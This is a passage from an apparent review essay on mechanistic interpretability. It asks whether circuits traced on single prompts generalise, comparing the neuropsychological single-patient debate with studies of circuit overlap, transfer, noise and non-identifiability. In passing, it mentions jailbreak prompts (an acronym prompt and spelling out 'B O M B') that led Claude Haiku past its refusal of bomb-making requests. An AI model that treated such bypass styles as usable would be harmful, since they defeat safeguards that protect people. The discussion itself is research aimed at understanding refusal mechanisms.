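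A second argument is an analogy with biology. Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope and point out that descriptive science has led to many conceptual breakthroughs. They think interpretability researchers are still looking for the right concepts. They argue that the hard part at this stage is thinking of the right hypothesis, and that exploring without fixed assumptions can turn up hypotheses nobody would have guessed. For instance, they expected Haiku to improvise its rhymes but found that it planned them. They admit that their sense of surprise is subjective, since they did not formally preregister their expectations.

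This is a good argument for tracing individual prompts but a weak one for generalising from them. A biologist who dissects one frog can say a lot about other frogs, because members of a species share a body plan and biologists have checked this on many animals. Nobody has done the equivalent for most classes of prompt. The researchers suggest that simpler tools, such as linear probes, may be enough to test a hypothesis once someone has it. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in the model's activations, and it takes little enough compute to run on thousands of prompts. It can measure how often a signal is present, but not whether the signal caused the output.

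A single case can also refute a universal claim. The "rabbit" poem is a counterexample to the claim that language models always wait until the end of a line to choose a rhyme, no matter how the researchers found it. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that they usually wait.

A counterexample is more secure when it depends on finding something than when it depends on not finding it. In the poem, the team found planning features, and intervening on them changed the output. The "B O M B" prompt is a less certain counterexample to the claim that Haiku refuses every bomb-making request through its "make a bomb" features. The team found no such features in the graph, but the transcoder could have missed them.

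### The argument from single patients

Cognitive neuropsychologists, who study people with brain damage to work out how the normal mind is organised, had a similar dispute in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1986 Alfonso Caramazza, a leading theorist in the field, argued that they should draw their conclusions from individual patients rather than group averages. His argument is the most developed defence of single cases, and at first sight it suits language models even better than people.

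The argument for studying single patients has three main premises. All normal minds share the same cognitive architecture. Brain damage alters part of that architecture and leaves the rest as it was. Patients differ in which part is damaged, and a researcher can't know how before studying each of them. A patient's behaviour therefore reflects both the shared architecture and that patient's own damage, so studying one patient can reveal something about the architecture everyone shares. An average over patients mixes different kinds of damage and may not describe any actual patient.

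We can only assume that people share an architecture, but we know that every prompt to a given model runs through the same weights. A feature or connection that a researcher finds on one prompt is therefore available on every other. Within a single token position, the strength of the connection between two features is also the same from prompt to prompt, apart from a scaling factor for normalisation. So if the harmful-request features promote the refusal features at one position, they will do so wherever both are active.

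The same network can process two prompts through different mechanisms. Only a tiny share of the features are active on any one token, and the prompt determines which ones, as well as what the model attends to and which competing signals are present. In the acronym jailbreak, the bomb-making features were strongly active by the comma, yet Haiku usually continued past it.

Caramazza wanted to learn about $M$, the architecture, so he did not need to know how common a patient's particular damage was. The corresponding claim for a language model is that one trace can reveal what the network contains. The claim that most jailbreaks use the traced mechanism is about prevalence, like a claim about how many patients have a certain deficit, and no one would estimate that from one patient.

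The premise about local damage drew the sharpest criticism. Kosslyn and Intriligator (1992), in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?*, call it "patently false". They argue that brain areas are so densely interconnected that damage to one disturbs the others, and that the brain may reorganise afterwards. They describe a patient, RV, who needed more time to take in complicated shapes when the shapes were made of filled cells in a grid. They suggest that damage had slowed his normal system for recognising shapes, so he relied on an intact system for locations whenever a grid was present. An impaired ability to register lines and corners doesn't seem to explain his difficulty, because removing the grid didn't make him faster overall, and covering the shapes with random lines didn't bring the difficulty back.

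Some of this criticism doesn't apply to language models. When researchers suppress a feature, they know exactly what they changed, and the weights can't reorganise in response. They can also observe the intermediate activations. Neuropsychologists of this school relied almost entirely on behaviour, which Kosslyn and Intriligator thought left too many theories possible. The example of RV is still relevant, though, because a network with one part suppressed may fall back on another. Its output then shows what the remaining parts do in unusual conditions, which may differ from what the suppressed part normally contributes. Attention can also change, as it did when the team suppressed Haiku's new-sentence features.

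Kosslyn and Intriligator objected to inferring the structure of the mind directly from patterns of deficit, but they accepted using single patients to constrain theories that also draw on other evidence. A traced prompt can serve well as that kind of constraint, since any general theory of how Haiku refuses has to fit the direct question, the acronym and "B O M B".

The remaining premise, that researchers can't know in advance which patients are alike, applies fully to prompts, as the direct question and "B O M B" showed. It is a reason to be wary of averaging over prompts, and equally a reason not to treat one prompt as representative of the others. Followed consistently, it leads researchers to analyse a series of cases individually and then compare them.

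In *The case against the case against group studies*, Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989) rejected the idea that only single patients permit valid inferences. They thought the debate over single cases and groups was unproductive, and that it was more useful to ask how best to form the abstractions a theory needs. For language models, that means deciding which prompts belong together and at what level of description two computations count as the same. Researchers can't settle either question from a single graph.

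## Circuits compared across many prompts of one simple task

For a few simple tasks, researchers can find out which prompts belong together instead of assuming it. They write hundreds of prompts, find a circuit for each prompt or group of prompts, and compare the circuits. The task they have used most is indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object (the person who receives the drink) and the name that appears only once.

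Researchers first mapped a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) by hand in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Simple tasks like this are the most favourable test of the idea that each task has one mechanism. The answer is a single word, so it is easy to measure. A researcher can generate any number of prompts from a template and make a matched control for each by changing one name. GPT-2 Small gets the basic versions right about 99% of the time, so few failures confuse the comparison. It is also clear which prompts belong to the class, whereas people disagree about which requests are harmful. If prompts this uniform use different mechanisms, there is little reason to assume that all refusals share one, or that all jailbreaks do.

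### Two ways to compare circuits

One way to compare circuits is by what they can do. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers let its connections work normally and give all the others the activations they had on a control prompt. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compute

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

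Here $m$ is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every connection takes its control value. Suppose the right answer is "Mary", the wrong one is "John", and $m$ is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and $-1$ for the empty circuit. Then $f = (3+1)/(4+1) = 0.8$.

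A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit. Of the 817 scores that Rai and colleagues tabulate, 125 fall outside this range. When the full model does hardly better than the empty circuit, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes unstable.

The other way is to compare the circuits' parts. Edge overlap is the Jaccard similarity of two sets of connections:

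$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two random sets, each containing 5% of a model's connections, have an overlap of about 0.026. When Rai and colleagues split one set of prompts in half and found a circuit on each half, the two circuits had an overlap of only 0.58, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 73% of their connections. In their experiments, then, about 0.58 is the most overlap one can expect between two circuits for the same kind of prompt.

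In a transfer test, researchers find a circuit on one set of prompts and measure its faithfulness on another. Two circuits may share many parts and still fail on each other's prompts, so high overlap does not guarantee transfer.

### A separate circuit for every prompt

A circuit averaged over a dataset can't show how individual prompts differ. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead traced a circuit for each prompt.

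The method starts with the attention heads that directly push the output towards the right name. For each head, it takes the word the head attends to and calculates how much each earlier component contributed to that attention. It then removes contributions from the calculation, most influential first, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the "signals" that caused the head to attend there. The method repeats this for the heads that produced the signals, and so works back through the model.

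The method explains why a head attends where it does, which the Haiku graphs leave out, but it doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal. It needs only one run of the model per prompt and no replacement model, which makes tracing many prompts practical.

The researchers balanced their prompts across fifteen wordings and two orders of names. The indirect object comes first in ABBA prompts ("Mary and John went to the store, John gave"), and the subject comes first in BABA prompts ("John and Mary went to the store, John gave"). They kept the prompts that the model answered correctly and treated each circuit as a set of connections, each paired with the direction its signal used. They defined the distance between two circuits as one minus their Jaccard similarity, and formed clusters by repeatedly merging the two groups with the smallest average distance between them.

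In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly by name order into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, and wording made no clear difference within either. In Pythia-160M, another small open model, they formed a larger number of small clusters based on wording. Classifying prompts by name order would therefore work well for GPT-2 Small but poorly for Pythia-160M.

Attention head (9,9) in GPT-2 Small copies the indirect object to the output in both name orders. But the signals it receives at the final word, "to", are very different in the two representative circuits, with a negative cosine similarity. Listing only the components involved would miss this difference.

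In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching mark at "to", and head (9,9) attends to "Kelly" because the two marks match. This can't work for ABBA prompts, where the indirect object is the first name in the pair. The signals in ABBA prompts are more general cues about parallel or repeated structures.

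A language model wrote these descriptions after reading texts where each signal was strong, and the researchers call the interpretations suggestive. In a larger automated test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a description that fitted those texts reliably better than random ones, compared with 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The difference between the signals is better supported than the descriptions, because the researchers measured it directly from the vectors.

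To compare clusters, the researchers represent each one by its medoid, the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in the cluster. Unlike an average, a medoid is the circuit for an actual prompt. It is also a better basis for generalising than the published Haiku examples, because the researchers selected it by a fixed rule after tracing the whole set, rather than for being readable or interesting. Its average distance to the others measures how typical it is. But a medoid doesn't show how widely its cluster varies, so a minority mechanism inside a loose cluster would go unnoticed.

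Franco and colleagues also ran the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then, within each order, by language. Translations of a prompt used many of the same components but partly different signals. Circuits for Spanish and Portuguese mixed more than those for the other languages, which fits how closely related the two are, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

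### Templates, samples and noise

Differences between circuits are evidence of different mechanisms only if they are larger than the noise in the circuit-discovery method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three sources of variation in results: drawing new prompts from the same source, rephrasing the prompts, and measuring faithfulness on one prompt at a time.

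To measure how much a circuit changes with the prompts used to find it, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit on each set and compared the overlaps. The usual method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), estimates how much each connection matters. It moves the input in small steps from the control prompt to the real one, records how sensitive the output is to the connection at each step, and multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in the connection's activation. Wu and colleagues instead weight the sensitivity at each step by how far the activation moved during that step. Their circuits were at least as stable across samples as those from EAP-IG, and often more so. Some of the disagreement between circuits in earlier work was therefore probably due to the method.

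They used this improved method to find a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts with different templates, then compared the circuits at a size where the average score was close to that of the full model. One task was subject-verb agreement, in which "The book on the table" should be followed by a singular verb. In GPT-2 Small, the templates for this task fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but had almost no connections in common across groups.

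The researchers found that the circuits depended on the prompt template in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M on all three tasks they examined, including IOI. This doesn't quite match Franco and colleagues' finding that wording made no clear difference in GPT-2 Small. The two teams used different tracing methods, and their templates may have differed in more than wording, so the results aren't directly comparable.

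Wu and colleagues argue from this that complete task circuits may be unattainable. The number of possible templates is effectively unlimited, so nobody can reliably predict how a model with an adjusted task circuit will behave on an unfamiliar template. They also tested sparsely trained models, which tend to have more compact circuits, and found no strong evidence that sparse training solves the problem.

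No list of templates can be complete, but many templates can share one mechanism. In the agreement task, the templates fell into just two groups. If there are usually so few groups, a modest random sample of templates would probably cover the common groups but could miss a rare one.

A circuit with a good average faithfulness score can score terribly on some prompts. Wu and colleagues attribute the worst of these scores mostly to the formula, because they tend to occur where the model's own behaviour is weak, which makes the denominator small. A very poor score on one prompt is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the model uses another mechanism for that prompt.

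### Testing a circuit on other versions of the task

Circuits may differ in their parts and still do the same job, so Rai and colleagues ran transfer tests. They used four tasks and three models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Besides IOI, the tasks were:

- addition, as in "10 + 50 =";
- entity binding, in which the prompt puts objects in labelled boxes (a medicine in box D, a rose in box C) and the model must name the object in one of them;
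- sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names.

They wrote 32 variants of these tasks. Some had more names or numbers, some had different word order or phrasing, and some replaced one kind of label with another, such as names with letters. For each variant, they found a circuit on 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of connections, and tested it on 200 others. They then compared the 136 pairs of variants that differed in only one respect.

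A circuit's score on another variant means little without knowing how well any circuit does there. The researchers therefore measured the shortfall, which for a circuit found on variant $i$ and tested on variant $j$ is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $D_j$ is the test set for variant $j$. To see how much a score can vary by chance, they drew 2,000 pairs of random resamples of each test set and recorded the difference that 95% of the pairs stayed within. They called the transfer a failure only if the shortfall was larger than this noise floor for both variants. The median floor was 0.056, but for one variant it was about 1.22, because of a denominator near zero, and they excluded the one pair that involved it.

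| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only about a third of the pairs transferred both ways. The researchers chose the variants, and 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, mostly from changing the length of the list or the position in it, so this fraction doesn't estimate how common two-way transfer is in general.

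One-way transfer was the most common result. For the two name orders in GPT-2 Small, for example, the BABA circuit scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, close to the ABBA circuit's 0.59. But the ABBA circuit scored only 0.52 on BABA prompts, where the BABA circuit scored 0.85. So the two clusters that Franco and colleagues found also differ in a transfer test, but only in one direction. Rai and colleagues suggest that in such cases one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

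The most striking gap is in Qwen's entity binding, where the prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks about one of them. On prompts that ask about the eighth object, the circuit for that position scores 0.93 and the circuit for the first position scores 0.27. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-position circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results give 0.80.) But the eighth-position circuit does very well on questions about the first object, scoring 1.22. Someone who had studied only questions about the first object would have a circuit that fails badly on the eighth, although the task, template and objects are the same.

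Between these extremes the change is gradual. Circuits for neighbouring positions overlap by 0.60 to 0.76, and the overlap falls steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth positions. Transfer weakens with distance in the same way. It would be hard to say how many mechanisms Qwen has for this task, and dividing the positions into two or three groups would be somewhat arbitrary.

Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that fail both ways as their best evidence of distinct mechanisms. Three of the seven, one from each model, compare IOI prompts about named people with prompts about "Person X" and "Person Y". This failure is unlikely to be an accident, since it recurs in three unrelated models. In GPT-2 Small, the name circuit scores 0.56 on letter prompts, where the letter circuit scores 0.83, and the letter circuit scores 0.60 on name prompts, where the name circuit scores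 0.73.

Some of the other four pairs are less convincing. Qwen's eighth-position circuit scores 0.96 on questions about the third object, so it reproduces nearly all of the model's behaviour there. It counts as a failure only because the third-position circuit scores 1.08. The noise floor also allows for chance in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. Circuits found from two halves of the same data overlapped by only 0.58, so the choice of discovery prompts could explain part of a small shortfall. Shortfalls of 0.3 or more are too large to explain this way.

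Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for the seven that failed both ways. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and adding three had an overlap of only 0.36, yet each worked as well as the other on both kinds of sum. Circuits with different structures can therefore be interchangeable, so low overlap alone doesn't show that two prompts use different mechanisms.

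None of the addition variants failed in both directions, although earlier research found that models add using a collection of heuristics rather than one algorithm. Rai and colleagues cite that work, along with a finding that models recall facts by adding up contributions from several independent mechanisms. These results can both hold if the numbers determine which heuristics apply, because each variant would then use a similar mix of heuristics, and a circuit found on one would include those needed for another. Several mechanisms can also contribute to the same answer, as several pathways did in most of the Haiku graphs.

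### Two mechanisms in one faithful circuit

If prompts within one task can use different mechanisms, it may seem odd that researchers have so often found a single circuit that explains a task well. Rai and colleagues investigated this by building datasets that they knew to be mixed. They combined two tasks in equal parts, found one circuit on the mixture with the standard method, and tested it on each task separately. For addition and entity binding in Llama, the scores were:

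| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits are useless on each other's prompts, which shows that they work differently. The circuit from the mixture does as well on each task as that task's own circuit. A researcher who had only the mixture circuit and its scores would see no sign that it covered two unrelated tasks.

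Of the circuit's connections, 28% also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The procedure combined the two circuits rather than finding a deeper mechanism that both tasks share.

Averaging probably explains this. A connection that matters a lot for half of the prompts and not at all for the rest keeps half its score in the average. Most connections matter little for any prompt, so half a high score is still enough to reach the top 5%, which has room for the important parts of both circuits.

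The same pattern held for all ten combinations of task pair and model that the researchers tested with EAP-IG. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, whereas single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. The pattern also held for one pair in GPT-2 Small when the researchers switched off connections directly instead of estimating their effects.

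The result depends somewhat on the method, however. With EAP, a faster and cruder version of EAP-IG, two of nine pairs did not show the blending. One was addition and entity binding in Llama, the pair in the table above. Its mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it captured one task and lost most of the other. Rai and colleagues say that mixing tasks can cause blending but does not always do so.

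They also varied the proportions in steps of 10%. When GPT-2 Small's dataset contained only sequence completion, the resulting circuit did worse on IOI than the empty circuit. With 30% IOI prompts, the circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit built for IOI alone, and with 40% it was equally faithful. By the same averaging argument, if a mechanism operates in only 2% of the prompts, its connections would keep a fiftieth of their scores, and most would probably score too low to be included in the circuit. Rai and colleagues raise the same concern about mechanisms that few examples use.

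A single average can therefore make several common mechanisms look like one, and it can leave out rare ones. Anyone who finds a highly faithful circuit for a large set of harmful requests would still need to test whether the set involves more than one mechanism. A simple check is to split the prompts by some plausible difference, find a circuit for each group and test whether each circuit also works on the other groups.

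### Grouping the prompts first

That check only works if the researcher guesses the right division. Rai and colleagues propose letting the attribution scores suggest one, and finding circuits only after grouping the prompts. Their method has four steps:

1. Score every connection on every prompt separately, without averaging.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score.
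3. Compress these sets to 20 numbers per prompt and cluster the prompts with a standard algorithm (k-means).
4. Find a circuit for each cluster in the usual way.

They compared the results with a control that grouped the same prompts at random. This is important because any division of the data gives somewhat different circuits.

On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts in GPT-2 Small, the method produced seven clusters, each with prompts from only one task. The clusters' circuits mostly did well on their own task and scored near zero on the other. Circuits from the random groups worked on both tasks, like the mixed circuits above.

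Separating versions of a single task was harder. For the seven pairs that had transferred in neither direction, all of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in a cluster dominated by one version, compared with 50% under random assignment. The circuits from these clusters clearly specialised in different versions for four of the seven pairs, while those from random groups did so for two. For pairs that had transferred in one or both directions, the clusters weren't consistently better than random groups.

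The researchers also set the number of clusters themselves in these within-task tests, because the automatic choice produced too many. Someone with a real set of jailbreaks wouldn't know what number to set. So the method can suggest where large differences lie, but it wouldn't reliably find subtle ones, and it can't show that a class has only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses to test. They leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster, which a researcher would need to do before using the clusters to make predictions.

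### Shared parts that every task uses

Two prompts can also have similar circuits simply because the model uses the same parts for nearly everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this by measuring whether circuits are consistent, meaning the same parts recur across prompts of the task, and specific, meaning other tasks don't also rely on those parts.

They studied six tasks, among them IOI, addition, logic problems and science questions, on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task they traced 1,000 prompts and took the top 10% of units as the circuit for each prompt. The task's circuit $S$ consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits $C_i$. They then measured how much of a typical prompt's circuit this shared set covers:

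$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They did this at two levels of detail. The coarse units were components, meaning whole attention heads and whole MLP layers, and these models have between 234 and 1,188 of them. The fine units were individual MLP neurons, and there are hundreds of thousands of those.

The component circuits were consistent, with a median reuse of 88.6% using EAP-IG and 78.4% using relevance patching. For most tasks, switching off the shared components also reduced accuracy more than switching off a random set of the same size and type. Taken alone, these results might suggest that each task has a single mechanism.

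But the component circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Switching off the circuit for a different task reduced accuracy nearly as much as switching off the task's own circuit. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with relevance patching. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, which made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. Each of these models has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP layers, and a circuit limited to 10% of the components has room for 23. The circuit for almost any task therefore contains most of the MLP layers and little else, which is why it recurs across prompts.

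The neuron circuits had the opposite problem. They were specific to their tasks, since switching off a task's own neurons did far more damage than switching off another task's. But the median reuse was only 3.9% with EAP-IG and 4.5% with relevance patching, meaning that nearly all the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit were missing from the shared set. Almost no neuron appeared in 85% of the prompts. The few shared neurons did matter for most tasks, but they describe very little of what happens on any one prompt.

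A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same prompts depending on the unit they choose. Nearly all prompts, even those from unrelated tasks, seem to share a mechanism when circuits are made of whole components, but nearly every prompt seems to have its own when circuits are made of neurons. Overlap between the circuits for two refusals should count as evidence of a shared mechanism only if it is clearly larger than the overlap between the circuits for a refusal and an unrelated prompt.

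The choice of method matters as much as the choice of unit. For the same task, component circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Overlap between circuits from studies that used different methods is therefore almost impossible to interpret.

Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits made of features, the units in attribution graphs, don't combine consistency and specificity either, even though researchers train features to be easier to interpret than neurons. The Haiku team's finding that its "during" prompts had no single feature in common also supports this.

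## When different circuits perform the same computation

Two circuits found on different sets of prompts can be interchangeable even if they overlap little. The model may use the same mechanism for both sets, and the circuit search may keep a different part of it each time.

Suppose two attention heads both copy the right word to the output, and either one is enough. A common way to find a circuit is to remove connections one at a time and restore a connection only if its removal changes the output by more than some threshold. On one set of prompts, removing the first head changes the output by slightly less than the threshold, because the second head makes up for it. The search drops the first head and keeps the second, which is now essential. On another set of prompts, removing the first head changes the output by slightly more than the threshold, so the search keeps it and drops the second.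 The two circuits contain different copying heads, although the model used both heads on every prompt.

### Copying common and rare words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words were. The task was literal sequence copying. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. Because the words are unrelated in meaning, the model can only find the answer by copying.

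The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training text of the Pythia models, a family of small open models. They used only lowercase words and matched word lengths across the bands. A fifth, control condition mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their natural frequency. For each of five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they drew three separate sets of prompts per condition and found a circuit for each set, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, removes connections as described above.

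The four larger models answered at least 92.9% of prompts correctly in every band. The smallest answered only 30% to 67% correctly, so its results are less reliable.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by connections found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
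| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

The last column gives accuracy as a share of the full circuit's. In every model, circuits from the same band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the gap is statistically reliable. In the largest model, the connections common to all conditions can hardly do the task on their own. From this table alone, a researcher might conclude that larger models develop separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

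But the circuits mostly worked on each other's prompts. The researchers took the connections common to all five conditions, added connections from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band the connections came from and by 0.733 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 0.010. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the connections' own band.

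The paper describes the added connections as unique to one band. But the test probably added every connection in that band's circuit outside the common core, because the gains match the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in all five models. The result is therefore better evidence that whole circuits transfer than that the unique connections are interchangeable.

The evidence is clearer when the core is defined more loosely, as the connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions. In every model above 70 million parameters, this looser core closes at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit. Connections unique to one band add almost nothing more.

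Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the search three times within each band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of a band's connections appeared in all three of its circuits, yet each circuit worked about as well on the prompts used to find the others as on its own. Across the models, only 1% to 2% of the connections unique to a band recurred in all three searches, compared with 57% to 82% of those in the strict core. Most of the apparent specialisation was therefore noise from the search, and they call it phantom specialisation.

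Circuits still did slightly better on their own band, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. This advantage stopped being statistically significant when the researchers replaced the removed connections with zeros or averages instead of values from a corrupted prompt, and they attribute it to the original procedure. The evidence for this is weak, because zeros left most of the larger models near chance, and with averages the advantage in the three largest models was bigger, at about 0.05 to 0.07, but too noisy to be significant. Whether or not they are right, the bands differ far less than one would expect from the overlap scores.

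### Swapping states, and a check on the tests

The researchers also replaced the model's vector at the final position with the vector from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band, to within 0.004.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because the swaps worked best late in the network, and in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M the best layer was the last one. By then the vector probably contains the answer, so the swap would succeed even if the model had found the answer in two different ways. The result shows that the bands represent the answer in the same form, but the transfer tests are better evidence of how the model computes it.

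To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained ten tiny transformers on a task designed to require two. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model must find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged copying but spared the memorised answers, while removing MLPs did the opposite. This confirmed that the six models used separate mechanisms before any search for circuits began.

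The same procedure separated the two rules in all six models. Circuits for one rule overlapped by 0.789 across repeated searches and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and adding the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the tests can detect two clearly separate mechanisms, but the control doesn't show that they would detect two that share many parts, which is more likely in a large model trained on ordinary text.

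In a smaller replication, the models had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. Circuits for different bands again differed in structure, but adding a circuit's connections improved performance on other bands by 94% to 99% as much as on its own. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions matched the full circuits' accuracy almost exactly. In Pythia-410M, circuits kept a small but significant advantage on their own band. The researchers didn't repeat the state swaps on this task.

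The study covers one family of small models, two simple tasks and one kind of variation. The circuits consist of connections between whole components, summed over all word positions, so the model could still process rare words differently at particular positions or through particular features. The transfer test could miss advantages below roughly 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

### Noise, and explanations that are equally good

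Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, explain why the search is so noisy. A circuit for a task is estimated from a sample of prompts, much as a poll is estimated from a sample of voters. They computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With EAP, the faster approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Because the circuit is made of the connections that rank highest on these noisy averages, small differences in the averages can produce quite different circuits.

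They then resampled the prompts 100 times, with replacement, and ran EAP-IG each time on three simple tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The circuits overlapped by 0.561 on average, close to the 0.58 that Rai and colleagues found between two halves of one dataset. But many of the circuits from the resampled prompts were poor, and on average their answers differed from the full model's on 44% of prompts. A method that finds better circuits may also be more stable, and Wu and colleagues did improve stability by changing how they scored connections.

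Changing the settings had an even larger effect. In one task, the model has to complete a range of years with a later year. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven settings gave circuits that disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so they matched its outputs about equally well. Yet their overlap with a reference circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability, which more prompts and better methods can reduce, from a deeper problem called non-identifiability, in which several explanations fit equally well however much data a researcher collects and however good the method is.

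An earlier study, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), demonstrated non-identifiability in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR without error. Interpreting the neurons in these circuits as logic gates gave an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms by intervening on the network's activations, and both passed perfectly.

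In toy networks, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers widened from two to five neurons. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. The researchers acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, and a large model that has to fit many tasks into its weights may leave less room for alternatives. Still, a circuit that can perform a task isn't necessarily the one the network relies on, so a single search isn't enough to establish which computation the model uses.

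### When one step appears as different features

Attribution graphs can also differ because of feature splitting. When a dictionary is large, training tends to divide a broad concept among several narrow features. For example, a transcoder may have separate features for harmful requests about chemicals and harmful requests about weapons, rather than one for all harmful requests. Two graphs can then contain different features at the same step, even if later layers respond to those features in the same way.

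Suppose a mechanism has three steps, and the transcoder has split each step into four equally common features, only one of which is active on any prompt. If the splits are independent, two random prompts have the same feature at a given step with probability 1/4, and at all three steps with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{64}$$

Every prompt uses the same mechanism, but only one pair in 64 would look fully alike. The generalisation that Lindsey and colleagues observe is therefore only a lower bound, and finding different features in two graphs does not show whether the prompts use different mechanisms.

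Swapping features between prompts can help show whether the prompts share a step. The swap of "Texas" for "California" features suggests that the later steps accept different features in the same role. Lindsey and colleagues made similar swaps with other places, and for some that aren't US states, they had to insert the new features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism. The strength needed could therefore serve as a rough measure of how closely two prompts share a step.

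### Why some variations transfer and others don't

Copying circuits transferred well across word frequencies, but circuits transferred both ways in only 43 of the 136 pairs of task variants that Rai and colleagues compared. One possible reason is that some changes to a prompt affect which clue leads to the answer. Changing the order of names, or the position of the object a question asks about, can do this, and a model that relies on one clue may then need another mechanism. Changing word frequency in a copying prompt leaves the rule, the layout and the position of the answer unchanged.

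The evidence fits this idea only partly. Replacing people's names with single letters leaves the layout unchanged, much as changing word frequency does, yet those circuits did not transfer in either direction in any of the three models. Letters may lack some clue that names provide, but nobody has shown this. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the layout of their task by removing the ten unrelated words, and the circuits still transferred almost fully, with an overlap of only 0.539.

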